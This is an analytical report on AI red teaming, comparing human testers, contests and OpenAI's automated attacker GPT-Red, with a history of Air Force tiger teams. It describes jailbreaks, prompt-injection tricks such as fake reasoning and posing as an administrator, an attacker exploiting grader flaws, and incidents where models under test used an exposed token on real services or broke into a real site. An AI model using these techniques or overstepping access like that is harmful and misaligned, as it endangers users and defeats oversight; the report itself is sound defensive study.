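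UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is an example of what such experts can do. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful hacking advice in response to every malicious query OpenAI had provided. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that reapplied the method whenever the model blocked them. A less skilled tester might have given up after the first refusal and reported that the safeguards worked.

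Government testers can run short of time, though. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI studied whether the new model's reasoning would remain easy to monitor. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Testing between launches is one way around this. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes that work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one release.

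Our insurer is unlikely to interest a government institute, which has more dangerous systems to study. The insurer could hire a specialist firm to test the forwarding tool and chat window, and pay a few individuals to check the advice about claims.

### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026. Most of what the company has announced so far is funding for research, although the name suggests a group of outsiders attacking Microsoft's products.

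Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), as did New York University's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

Microsoft says it left these gifts unrestricted because it did not want to steer research towards product requirements or fixed deliverables. Emily Tseng's lab in Washington studies digital safety and technology's role in people's relationships, while the New York group studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI. Both may produce ideas that testers later use, but neither has to attack Copilot, so customers cannot use the gifts to judge how safe a Microsoft product is.

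The researchers benefit from being free to choose their own questions, but not every recipient is new to the company. Tseng had recently finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to its AI safety work.

The other part of EXTRA is a network of specialists who will take part directly in Microsoft's red teaming where its own staff lack knowledge of a language, culture, technical field or type of attack. This could bring real improvements, but in July Microsoft was still assembling the network and reported no tests by its members.

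### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan is a security company in Pittsburgh that two Carnegie Mellon professors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded in 2023. It runs Arena, a website where people compete for money by making AI systems break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the Arena community at about 15,000 people, but that is the number of members in its online chat channel, and far fewer take part in any one contest.

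One contest tested prompt injection, the kind of attack in the garage's invoice, by asking contestants to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, an average of nearly 590 per person, and beat every model at least once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI wrote the paper with Gray Swan.

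An internal team would struggle to match that volume and variety. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a security team probably would not have thought to recruit. However, contestants attack simulated workplaces that Gray Swan has built. Their success should concern anyone who deploys an agent, but it does not show whether a particular product is vulnerable.

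Prize pools are large, but most participants earn little or nothing. In an earlier contest with UK AISI, Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 of the thousands who took part, an average of about $1,070 each. In October 2026 the company launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, told Forbes that he had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. His account appears in Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of the original article.

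According to Forbes BiH, Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and AI laboratories provide most of its revenue. Eleven system cards, the safety documents published with new models, mention the firm. The contests are not its main product, but it uses the contestants' attacks to train Shade, an AI agent that continually attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, which monitors a model and blocks harmful replies or forbidden uses of tools. The data company Snowflake uses Gray Swan's software to test the agents it sells to its own customers. Investors recently valued Gray Swan at $200 million. Kolter also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees major launches, so he has a role at one of his firm's customers.

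Developers can reuse contest attacks to compare models. For GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan took 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 contests and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The OpenAI system card reports a rate of 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement against known attacks, but contestants wrote these attacks months before Astra's release, and people who had studied the new model might succeed more often.

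Public contests use models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI laboratories, sometimes using models without safeguards. Only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements can enter the private contests.

### Advice on hiring a testing firm

Salesforce hired an outside firm to test Agentforce for Developers, a tool that helps programmers write code. The firm tried to make it produce biased or toxic output. Cha, Lugo and Tan draw on this experience to advise other companies in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*.

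They recommend hiring a firm with a record of adversarial testing and experience in the customer's field. Its testers should understand the product and its vocabulary, and be able to write software that generates useful attacks in bulk. The customer should give them examples of good and bad attack prompts, then check samples of their work during the test instead of waiting for the final report. It should also limit the test to one group of products or a few risks, because a firm asked to attack everything will not test any part thoroughly.

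The insurer could follow most of this easily. It might ask the firm to focus on uploaded documents, and it might reject a first batch of prompts that only tried to make the assistant swear. But sample prompts and a narrow scope encourage outsiders to look where the company already looks. Cha and colleagues value outside firms because they find what internal testers miss, so a sensible contract would give the firm some time to attack whatever it likes.

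Salesforce doesn't say what the firm found. Its account gives only one figure, a 90% drop in problematic replies to adversarial prompts after testing by its own staff.

### What outside testing costs

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside campaigns take so much money and staff time that smaller organisations may be unable to run them on a large scale. They also note that the results can become outdated, since a company may change its model or product soon after the testers finish. Turning the testers' reports into automated tests offsets some of the expense.

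Testers may discover something that would be dangerous to publish. A new jailbreak is useful to criminals until the company fixes it, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about it. Companies respond by setting strict access rules and controlling disclosure.

Early access is also valuable in itself. A researcher who tests an unreleased model can start related work before rivals have seen it, and a tester with business interests may gain a commercial lead. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say companies need to address it, but they don't propose a solution. Inviting different people each time would spread the advantage, though companies would lose experienced testers.

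Qualified testers are becoming harder to find. As models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and must work harder to get one. Fredrikson says that in 2024, Arena contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill, and he told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new contestants, and Fredrikson thinks students without a technical background can still become competent fairly quickly.

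Outside tests have recently caused security incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes two from July. In one, UK AISI had given models internet access for a hacking exercise and switched off some safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's task covered only a simulated network, but it used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with real outside services. In the other, the testing firm Irregular meant to keep its exercise offline but had configured it wrongly. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site.

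OpenAI responded by reviewing how it agrees on the scope of tests with outside testers, when it allows safeguards to be lowered, and how testers must isolate their systems. It also plans to recommend security controls to its partners for higher-risk work. A specialist firm can probably afford these controls, but a small university lab may have to give up that kind of testing.

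## The case for automated attackers with human support

An insurer that finds good outside testers still can't bring them back every time it changes its assistant. If its engineers change the instructions, filters or model 40 times a year, two weeks of testing for each change would add up to 80 weeks. Supporters of automated attackers want software to do most of this work. The software can attack every new version overnight, leaving people free to work on the problems it handles badly.

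Expert attackers are also expensive for the number of attacks they produce. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that shows untrusted text to a model as a picture. For the study, seven specialists spent 144 hours attacking a simulated banking agent, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, or about 20 an hour, and 386 worked against at least one model, at about $52 per success. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the growing number of AI products at Microsoft made fully manual testing impractical.

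A few hundred successful attacks may expose many faults, but they are too few to train a model to resist attacks in general, because the model can learn to recognise those examples and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the company's automated attacker on 15 July, argues that human exercises cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs.

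Software could already write attacks in bulk, but Beutel, Xiao and colleagues observe in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, and rarely both. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained automated attacker to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Atlas's web-browsing agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red came next and received more training than its predecessors.

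### How GPT-Red learns to attack

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders, all language models, improve by competing with each other.

A round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, such as answering a question using a user's emails. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to a stranger. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the program checks that it follows the rules, inserts it in the chosen place and lets the defender continue the task.

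GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal, but nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach. A defender earns a reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's job. Without the second condition, it could do well by refusing to do anything. When the goal is to extract forbidden information, the program scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score, and the defender is trained to lower it.

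Because the defenders keep learning, an attack that works in one round soon stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. Early in training, it wrote blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it learned to write text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, which the defender treated as its own earlier conclusions.

Using several defenders also keeps the attacks varied. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, it tailored its attacks to each, and an attack that beat one did not always work on the rest.

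OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it spends on the same stage of training for its commercial models. It then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. For one set of attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole categories of work, including all tasks in which an agent writes software. On the held-back material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors or ambiguous cases, but the training clearly did not stop every attack.

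### Was the comparison with people fair?

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, in an internal copy of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest from late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so this was a reasonable test of whether its skills carried over to new ones. But the contest paper shows that GPT-Red and the people did not compete on equal terms.

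The contestants had less reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), they competed for $40,000 and could switch freely among the 13 models, whose names the organisers had hidden. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part of the contest and received the fewest attempts. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so many of the others barely took part.

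Both sides could see the conversation they were attacking, try an attack, and revise it. But GPT-Red's testing tool could give it more feedback, including comments from an AI judge and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of its reply. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack nearly worked.

Other differences may have made the contestants' job easier or harder. The organisers switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning, which may have weakened its defences. They also required contestants to hide the attack from the user, so an attack failed if the agent did the harmful thing and then told the user. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's copy kept these conditions.

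The two percentages probably don't measure the same thing either. OpenAI's 13% for humans seems to be how often a single human-written attack worked, since Wallace and colleagues describe it as an average attack success rate. GPT-Red's 84% is the result after it had tested and improved its attack on each scenario. Together, the human contestants succeeded in well over 13% of scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the contest's 41 scenarios, or about 32%.

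The same experiment also helps to separate the effects of practice and training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test and revise, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not consider.

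An earlier study had the opposite result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with several automated methods and a contest of more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This way of counting favours people, because a scenario counts as beaten if any one of hundreds of contestants beats it. The search method also lacked GPT-Red's training. (Milad Nasr, who led this study, later worked on GPT-Red.)

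Neither study gave people and software the same target, tools and hours. GPT-Red is very probably better than most contestants at finding a working attack in a scenario someone else has written. We know less about how it compares with a good professional who has a week and the same testing tool.

OpenAI also presented the imitation of a model's private reasoning as GPT-Red's own discovery. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an outside team developed a very similar attack at around the same time, although OpenAI says GPT-Red found it before the team published. Contestants used fake reasoning too, in nearly 14,000 of the attempts that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. It succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate of any strategy they identified. GPT-Red's advantage may come more from trying every variation of an idea until one succeeds than from having new ideas.

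AI developers have continued to pay people to attack AI systems since GPT-Red appeared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest in July and August 2026 and a new bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

### The vending machine and the 0.05% failure rate

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical jobs, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent called Vendy ran it, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received three goals, a simulation to practise on and a description of Vendy. It achieved all three goals against the live agent, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting Vendy to order something worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.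 In the live attack, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator.

The attack on Vendy shows more convincingly than the contest that GPT-Red can attack an unfamiliar product, because Vendy was a complete system in daily use. But GPT-Red had practised on an accurate simulation of Vendy, which an ordinary criminal would not have had. OpenAI also did not report asking any people to attack Vendy, and a person might well have thought of posing as an administrator.

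OpenAI's best defensive result is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the user types the attack into the chat to override the operator's instructions. That figure doesn't apply to the dishonest garage's invoice, which is an indirect injection because the attack arrives in a document.

Even at this low rate, a million such attempts would produce about 500 successful attacks (1,000,000 × 0.0005). If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would need 1,386 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. An attacker who found one that worked could reuse it until somebody noticed.

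Real attackers might do better than 0.05% because GPT-5.6 has trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may cope worse with a different style. GPT-Red's own attacks on the model succeeded more often in other tests, at just under 4% in the copied contest and, according to MIT Technology Review, just under 23% for a selection of its strongest attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack they replayed from the 2025 contest, once a person had corrected a grading mistake. But Gray Swan estimated a 27.0% success rate per scenario against the same model using attacks from early 2026, which suggests that resistance to older attacks is a poor guide to resistance to newer ones.

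Many real attackers would succeed less often than GPT-Red. The garage cannot practise on an identical copy of the assistant or see what the customer will ask it. A deployed product may also have filters, and staff who suspend suspicious accounts. OpenAI left such protections out when it ran GPT-Red on the copied contest, and says this made the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve.

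### Turning a human finding into an automated test

OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, so the insurer can't use it. But the insurer can still turn its own testers' discoveries into tests that run at each product update. The DALL-E 3 tests that Ahmad and colleagues describe are a simple model for this. GPT-4 wrote variants of the testers' prompts and graded the results.

Each step can introduce errors. The seeds reflect what the testers happened to try, and OpenAI built tests for only some of the subjects where the testers had found problems. If all the insurer's seeds are invoices, its tests may never include a photograph of a damaged car with an instruction on the number plate.

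Variants of a harmful request can lose the feature that made the original dangerous. A reworded request for a picture of self-harm might become a request for a child with a bandaged knee, which the product ought to draw. A test that expects a refusal would then penalise the correct response. Variants can also be so similar that a thousand of them test little more than the original did.

The grader can miss real failures and report false ones. Suppose the insurer generates 1,000 variants of the garage's invoice, and 200 of them no longer contain a usable instruction. The assistant leaks the claims file in 40 of the other 800 cases, or 5%. The grader misses ten of these leaks and wrongly reports leaks in 19 of the 960 safe runs. The insurer counts 49 failures in 1,000 tests, or 4.9%. This is close to 5% only because the errors happen to offset each other. An engineer who investigated the 49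 cases would waste time on 19 false alarms and miss ten real leaks.

To detect a leak, the insurer can check the outgoing email instead of using an AI grader. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in 46 attack scenarios built around ten real applications. In one, a seller posts a product review that tries to make a shopper's assistant email the shopper's order details to the seller. The attack counts as successful only if real customer data appears in the outgoing mail, because the assistant may falsely claim to have sent it.

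### Where people are still needed

Someone at the insurer has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can judge whether the burst-pipe answer was harmful, because email logs can't settle that question. A false promise of payment is obviously a failure, but a reply so cautious that a customer with a valid claim gives up is harder to classify.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) regard such decisions as subjective and often uncertain. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes the second Generative Red Team contest, where judges spent a whole weekend assessing every report by hand. Better automated graders could reduce that time, but people would still have to decide which harms matter.

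People also have an advantage with unfamiliar products. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that organisers give to human and AI testers, and concludes that people can use their judgement to turn a general description into a plan of attack. AI testers can work through any interface, but they need detailed instructions about methods. Vendy is only a partial counterexample, because GPT-Red devised its own attack but OpenAI's staff had chosen the goals and provided the simulation.

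An automated tool can also fail without anyone realising. If it finds nothing wrong with the insurer's assistant, the assistant may have resisted every attack, or the tool may never have managed to upload a document. Zhou and colleagues built GreyZone because a clean result from a commercial testing service is ambiguous in the same way. A human tester would notice the upload button. The insurer could at least have its engineers plant a fault and check that the tool finds it.

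Long conversations are another weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several messages, and on images. According to MIT Technology Review, human attackers would have little trouble with the back-and-forth that GPT-Red handles poorly. That is plausible, but the contest didn't test it because each attack had only one turn. People may well lose this advantage, since OpenAI plans to train GPT-Red's successors on more of these cases. For now, OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks it to find all the variations.

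The need to check the grader will probably last longer. A human tester usually learns the verdict after the attack, but an automated attacker uses the grader's score to choose what to try next. If the grader has a flaw, the attacker can learn to exploit that instead of a weakness in the product. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the defender had instructions not to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automated check counted the reply as a violation. They say their attackers often exploit ambiguities like this. Because of this risk, Nasr and colleagues, who also found AI graders unreliable, manually verified all their successful attacks.

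The insurer could ask a claims handler to reread a random sample of the replies its grader has passed. If the handler reads 100 and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the passed replies could be bad, at 95% confidence. In 10,000 passed replies, that would be as many as 300 wrong answers about burst pipes.

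## What testers find and what their findings prove

A claims handler who reads 100 replies and finds nothing wrong hasn't ruled out hundreds of bad ones among those they didn't read. Sceptics make a similar point about all adversarial testing, whoever does it. A red team that makes the insurer's assistant leak a claims file has proved that the assistant has a fault, but it can't prove that few faults remain, because its report leaves out any it missed.

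Testers who attacked computers for the US Air Force were already making this argument in the 1970s, and they had good evidence for it.

### The Air Force tiger teams

Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, took part in several tiger-team attacks on computers that others had proposed as safe for sensitive information. Schell's *Computer Security* (1979) describes how the team worked as an ordinary user with access to a small part of the system and tried to reach the rest. In every evaluation Schell joined, the team found serious weaknesses within a few hours or days.

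Some of the faults were simple. An IBM machine that held confidential purchasing information would print everyone's passwords if a user asked for the password file by name. GCOS, a General Electric system at the Pentagon, copied part of its password list into memory when somebody logged in, and left the copy where a user could easily print it. Another government organisation then put a lot of work into fixing essentially the same system, but the tiger team got around the fixes, and this time it could also reach classified information on other computers in the network.

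Multics, a system that many people could use at once, was a harder target. Schell thought it had the best security design his team had met. But Multics checked whether a user was entitled to make a request before carrying it out, and the user could change the request between the two steps. The programmers had created this weakness by taking a shortcut to make the system faster. The insurer's chat window has a similar fault, since its server checks one version of the conversation and the model may receive another.

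Honeywell built a new Multics computer that corrected all the implementation flaws the team had reported. The team attacked it at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, and broke in again through a flaw Honeywell had introduced while correcting the earlier ones.

The team also planted a fault of its own. It added a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, to Honeywell's master copy of Multics. The trap door took up fewer than 10 of about 100,000 instructions. Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and sent it out to customers with the rest of the software. Karger and Schell, in *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 paper that reprints the team's 1974 report, say that it came to light about a year after the report, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. (Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*,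 writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in that generation of Multics. Karger and Schell are probably right, since they put it there.)

Schell concluded that attacking a system and patching the holes was a poor way to make it secure. In his experience, new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Repairs were also likely to be faulty, because the design was as difficult for the person repairing it as for the person who made the original oversights. An enemy needed only one hole that the designer had missed, and testing every possible program would take far too long to be feasible.

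He thought the Air Force was in one sense lucky that its computers were so insecure. The greater danger would come when tiger teams started to fail to break in, because people could then plausibly treat that failure as proof of security.

Schell had a stake in the argument. He had come up with the main alternative, the security kernel, and was writing after the Air Force had ended the programme developing it. He also drew only on evaluations in which he had taken part. But the people he attacked do not dispute the main facts. Van Vleck, who helped develop Multics, recalls that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting at Honeywell.

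### Red teaming as theatre

Karger and Schell also describe how a company can misuse a test. Honeywell said in a press release that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that all of them were now fixed, and that the Air Force "certified" the system's security. The team had concluded in its report that Multics was not certifiably secure.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* similarly argues that offering AI red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. The paper examines six exercises, on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the DEF CON hacker conference, along with 104 research papers. All six found risky or harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three produced public examples of what the testers had found. The organisations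 often gave few details of their repairs, so readers could not tell whether the repairs had worked.

A company that has fixed a fault has no reason to hold the product back, so a decision to release isn't damning in itself. But an outsider cannot distinguish this company from one that would have launched whatever its testers found. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do better work in private. They chose their cases from public reports and news stories, all from 2024 or earlier.

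Their survey also suggests that researchers have put much of their effort into the wrong faults. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that depend on context and that people may disagree about, such as hate speech. Only 19 concentrated on outcomes that should never happen in any context, such as the release of private information, and another 14 covered both. An insurer would find more ways in these papers to make its assistant say something offensive than to make it send a claims file to a stranger. Several later projects, including Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, have worked on the second problem.

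Testers with little time also tend to choose easy targets. In some exercises, testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because they could produce it quickly, so complicated risks may have gone untested. A large number of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of a thorough test. One of the six exercises led to a public collection of 38,961 attacks, but we can't tell from that number how many different faults the testers found.

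Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teams focus too narrowly on the model and miss failures that arise when it interacts with other software and people. The insurer's leak is one of these failures, and teams that tested the model and the forwarding tool separately could have passed both.

Some effects take months to appear. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to consider a product's effect on its users' behaviour as well as its immediate output. The insurer's customers might stop reading their policies because the assistant's summaries are convenient, and then miss an exclusion they would once have noticed. A tester could spend two weeks attacking the assistant without discovering this.

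### Testing as a guide to repairs

Supporters of red teaming can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still argue that a test is useful if it shows engineers what to repair, even when it can't prove that the product is safe.

Karger worked at an IBM laboratory that carried out authorised attacks. His 2002 paper with Schell says that penetration testing can identify vulnerabilities for repair, but that when a team finds nothing, we learn only that this team found nothing. In all six cases in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the paper is less critical of red teaming than its talk of theatre suggests.

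Multics itself is good evidence for this reply. Honeywell at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system, saying it was already secure enough. The Air Force carried out the attack to show that it wasn't. Honeywell then added stronger access controls and supplied them to all its customers, and in 1985 Multics passed a demanding government security evaluation.

Some of the repairs were much better than others. In one attack, the team gave the system a pointer that led to harmless data when the system checked it and to protected data when the system used it. MIT, which ran one of the machines, responded by banning the special code that made the pointer change. The 1974 report called this a brute-force solution that blocked one trick but did not fix the general problem. Van Vleck says the same kind of attack led two other Multics developers to propose a hardware change, so that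 newer machines made these checks automatically. According to the 1974 report, the new hardware stopped the attacks that had worked on the old machine.

The newer Multics resisted a whole family of old attacks but also contained at least one new fault. The engineers had used a few examples to find and remove a weakness in the design, though a tester who only counted faults might have seen little progress.

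Schell's solution was to make security depend on a security kernel, a short program that controls every access to information. The kernel must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and simple enough for people to verify completely. A laboratory version from 1974 had about 1,000 instructions. With such a kernel, the rest of the system could contain mistakes or deliberate trap doors without exposing secrets.

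Nobody can verify a large language model in this way, but the insurer could apply the idea when it restricts its forwarding tool to a list of approved addresses. If a short program outside the model enforced the restriction, engineers could read all of it and work out what it would do with any address. The red team would then check their reasoning, for example by looking for a way to alter the list or send a file by another route.

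This would protect the claims file from most strangers, though an approved repairer might still receive medical details it had no right to see. It would not help with the burst-pipe answer, where the harm comes from what the assistant tells the customer. For that kind of fault, the insurer has to rely much more on testing.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the insurer repairs its assistant and runs 3,000 tests without a failure. If the assistant's true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of a clean run would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this bound.

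A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because it would mean 200 failures a year if customers upload 200,000 documents annually. The insurer would have to pass 30,000 tests to bring the bound down to 0.01%.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. The insurer might have written 30 different invoices and uploaded each one 100 times. It would then have learned a lot about those 30 invoices but much less about invoices in general. If an invoice that fails to fool the assistant once will nearly always fail, the insurer has only about 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the share of invoices that would fool the assistant is about 9.5%.

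The tests must also resemble real use. For ordinary mistakes, the insurer can manage this reasonably well. It could give the assistant a random sample of questions that customers have asked its call centre, and have claims handlers mark the answers. If all 3,000 answers in a sample were right, the insurer could be fairly confident that the assistant would get no more than about one in a thousand similar questions wrong. The result would become less reliable as customers' questions changed.

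No equivalent sample of attacks exists, because attackers choose what to send. They can see which attempts fail, change their approach and try again. This chance to revise probably explains part of GPT-Red's advantage over human contestants. Attackers can also buy a method or, as Schell pointed out, practise on a similar system where nobody is watching.

If there were 10,000 ways to disguise the instruction in the garage's invoice, and exactly one always worked, the insurer could test 3,000 at random and have a 70% chance of missing it. The 0.1% bound would still be correct, since only 0.01% of the disguises work. But a criminal who worked through the list would find the successful disguise after about 5,000 attempts on average, and could then use it on every customer with a 100% success rate.

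The tiger team that tested Multics wrote a program to check the computer's security hardware once a minute. The program ran for 1,100 hours over a year, rotating through 22 tests and trying each one between 2,108 and 3,526 times. In one test, it tried to read information without permission 3,148 times. None of the 22 tests revealed a failed component.

While experimenting with this program, however, the team noticed that a particular sequence of instructions made the hardware skip its permission checks. The checks failed only when the instructions sat in exactly the right places. Random use would almost never have produced this arrangement, but anyone who knew about it could reproduce it at will. Honeywell told the team informally that a modification to the machine at MIT had introduced the error, and that engineers had then copied the modification to every other site.

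The team designed its tests to measure how often parts broke down by chance, and from thousands of clean results it reasonably concluded that the hardware was reliable, but not that it was secure. The insurer should be equally careful to say what its own 3,000 tests measured.

### Do insiders and outsiders find different faults?

If a clean result from one team proves little, a second team might help, but only if it finds problems the first team missed. Supporters of outside testing expect outsiders to do this because employees can grow too familiar with a product to imagine how it might fail.

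Schell's experience supports a slightly different idea, that new people find new faults whoever employs them. His own team is hard to classify as internal or external. He and Karger attacked Multics as outsiders, but they knew it well because both had worked on it at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. They had left months before anyone considered the evaluation. Any user of the MIT machine could also read the system's source code.

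That knowledge may have helped them guess where the developers had been careless. The developers had removed a restriction on part of the processor, then realised that code throughout the most privileged part of the system depended on it. They began looking for all the affected code but never finished. The tiger team suspected this, found code the developers had missed, and used it to break in. A complete stranger might not have known about the search.

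Larger studies exist for ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bug bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They compared the flaws outsiders reported for a reward with all the patched flaws in each browser's security advisories.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost over three years | $580,000 | $570,000 |
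| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Outsiders found about a quarter of the flaws, even though both browsers had professional security staff. Finifter and colleagues judged both programmes good value compared with hiring full-time researchers. Most people who received a reward received only one. Each newcomer may have brought an idea or two that nobody else had tried, or people may have given up because the work paid badly.

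How a company pays outsiders may also affect how much they participate. Chrome offered mostly small rewards with a chance of a very large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* quotes the study's finding of a "stark difference" in outside participation between the two. Chrome paid out more than two and a half times as many rewards as Firefox for about the same money. The browsers differed in other ways, so we can't be sure the payment scheme was the reason.

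These percentages don't show that employees would never have found the flaws, since they might have found some a month later. An outside report is most valuable when a criminal would otherwise have found the flaw before employees did, and a count of reports can't measure that. Employees also didn't necessarily find all the remaining flaws, since outsiders can report a problem without earning a reward.

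The results may not carry over to AI products either. Outsiders can read most of the code in Chrome and all of it in Firefox, but an insurer's customers see only a chat window. Browser flaws are also usually easier to reproduce. Two people who report the same crash can generally establish that they have found one flaw. When two people get bad advice about burst pipes, in different words and on different days, it can be hard to tell whether they have found one flaw or two.

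There is much less evidence about AI products. None of the accounts from Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce discussed earlier compares what internal and external testers found in the same version of a product. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues still called for guidelines on whether red teaming works better inside or outside a company. They found that crowds of short-term testers and teams of chosen experts explored different risks. But the crowds had less time and access, so the testers' backgrounds may not explain the difference.

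The insurer could run its own fair comparison. It would give its staff and an outside firm the same version of the assistant, the same number of hours and the same access, and keep the two groups from talking to each other. Someone who did not know which group wrote each report would then decide which reports described the same fault.

### Estimating the faults that both groups missed

The same comparison would let the insurer estimate how many faults remain. Suppose that the insiders find 40 faults and the outsiders find 30, and that 12 faults appear on both lists. The outsiders have found 12 of the insiders' 40, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all the faults in the product, their 30 faults imply a total of 100:

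40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Between them, the two groups have found 58 different faults (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They mark and release some fish, then see what share of the next catch has marks. *STADS* (2018) applies related ecological methods to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species that testers may not have seen yet.

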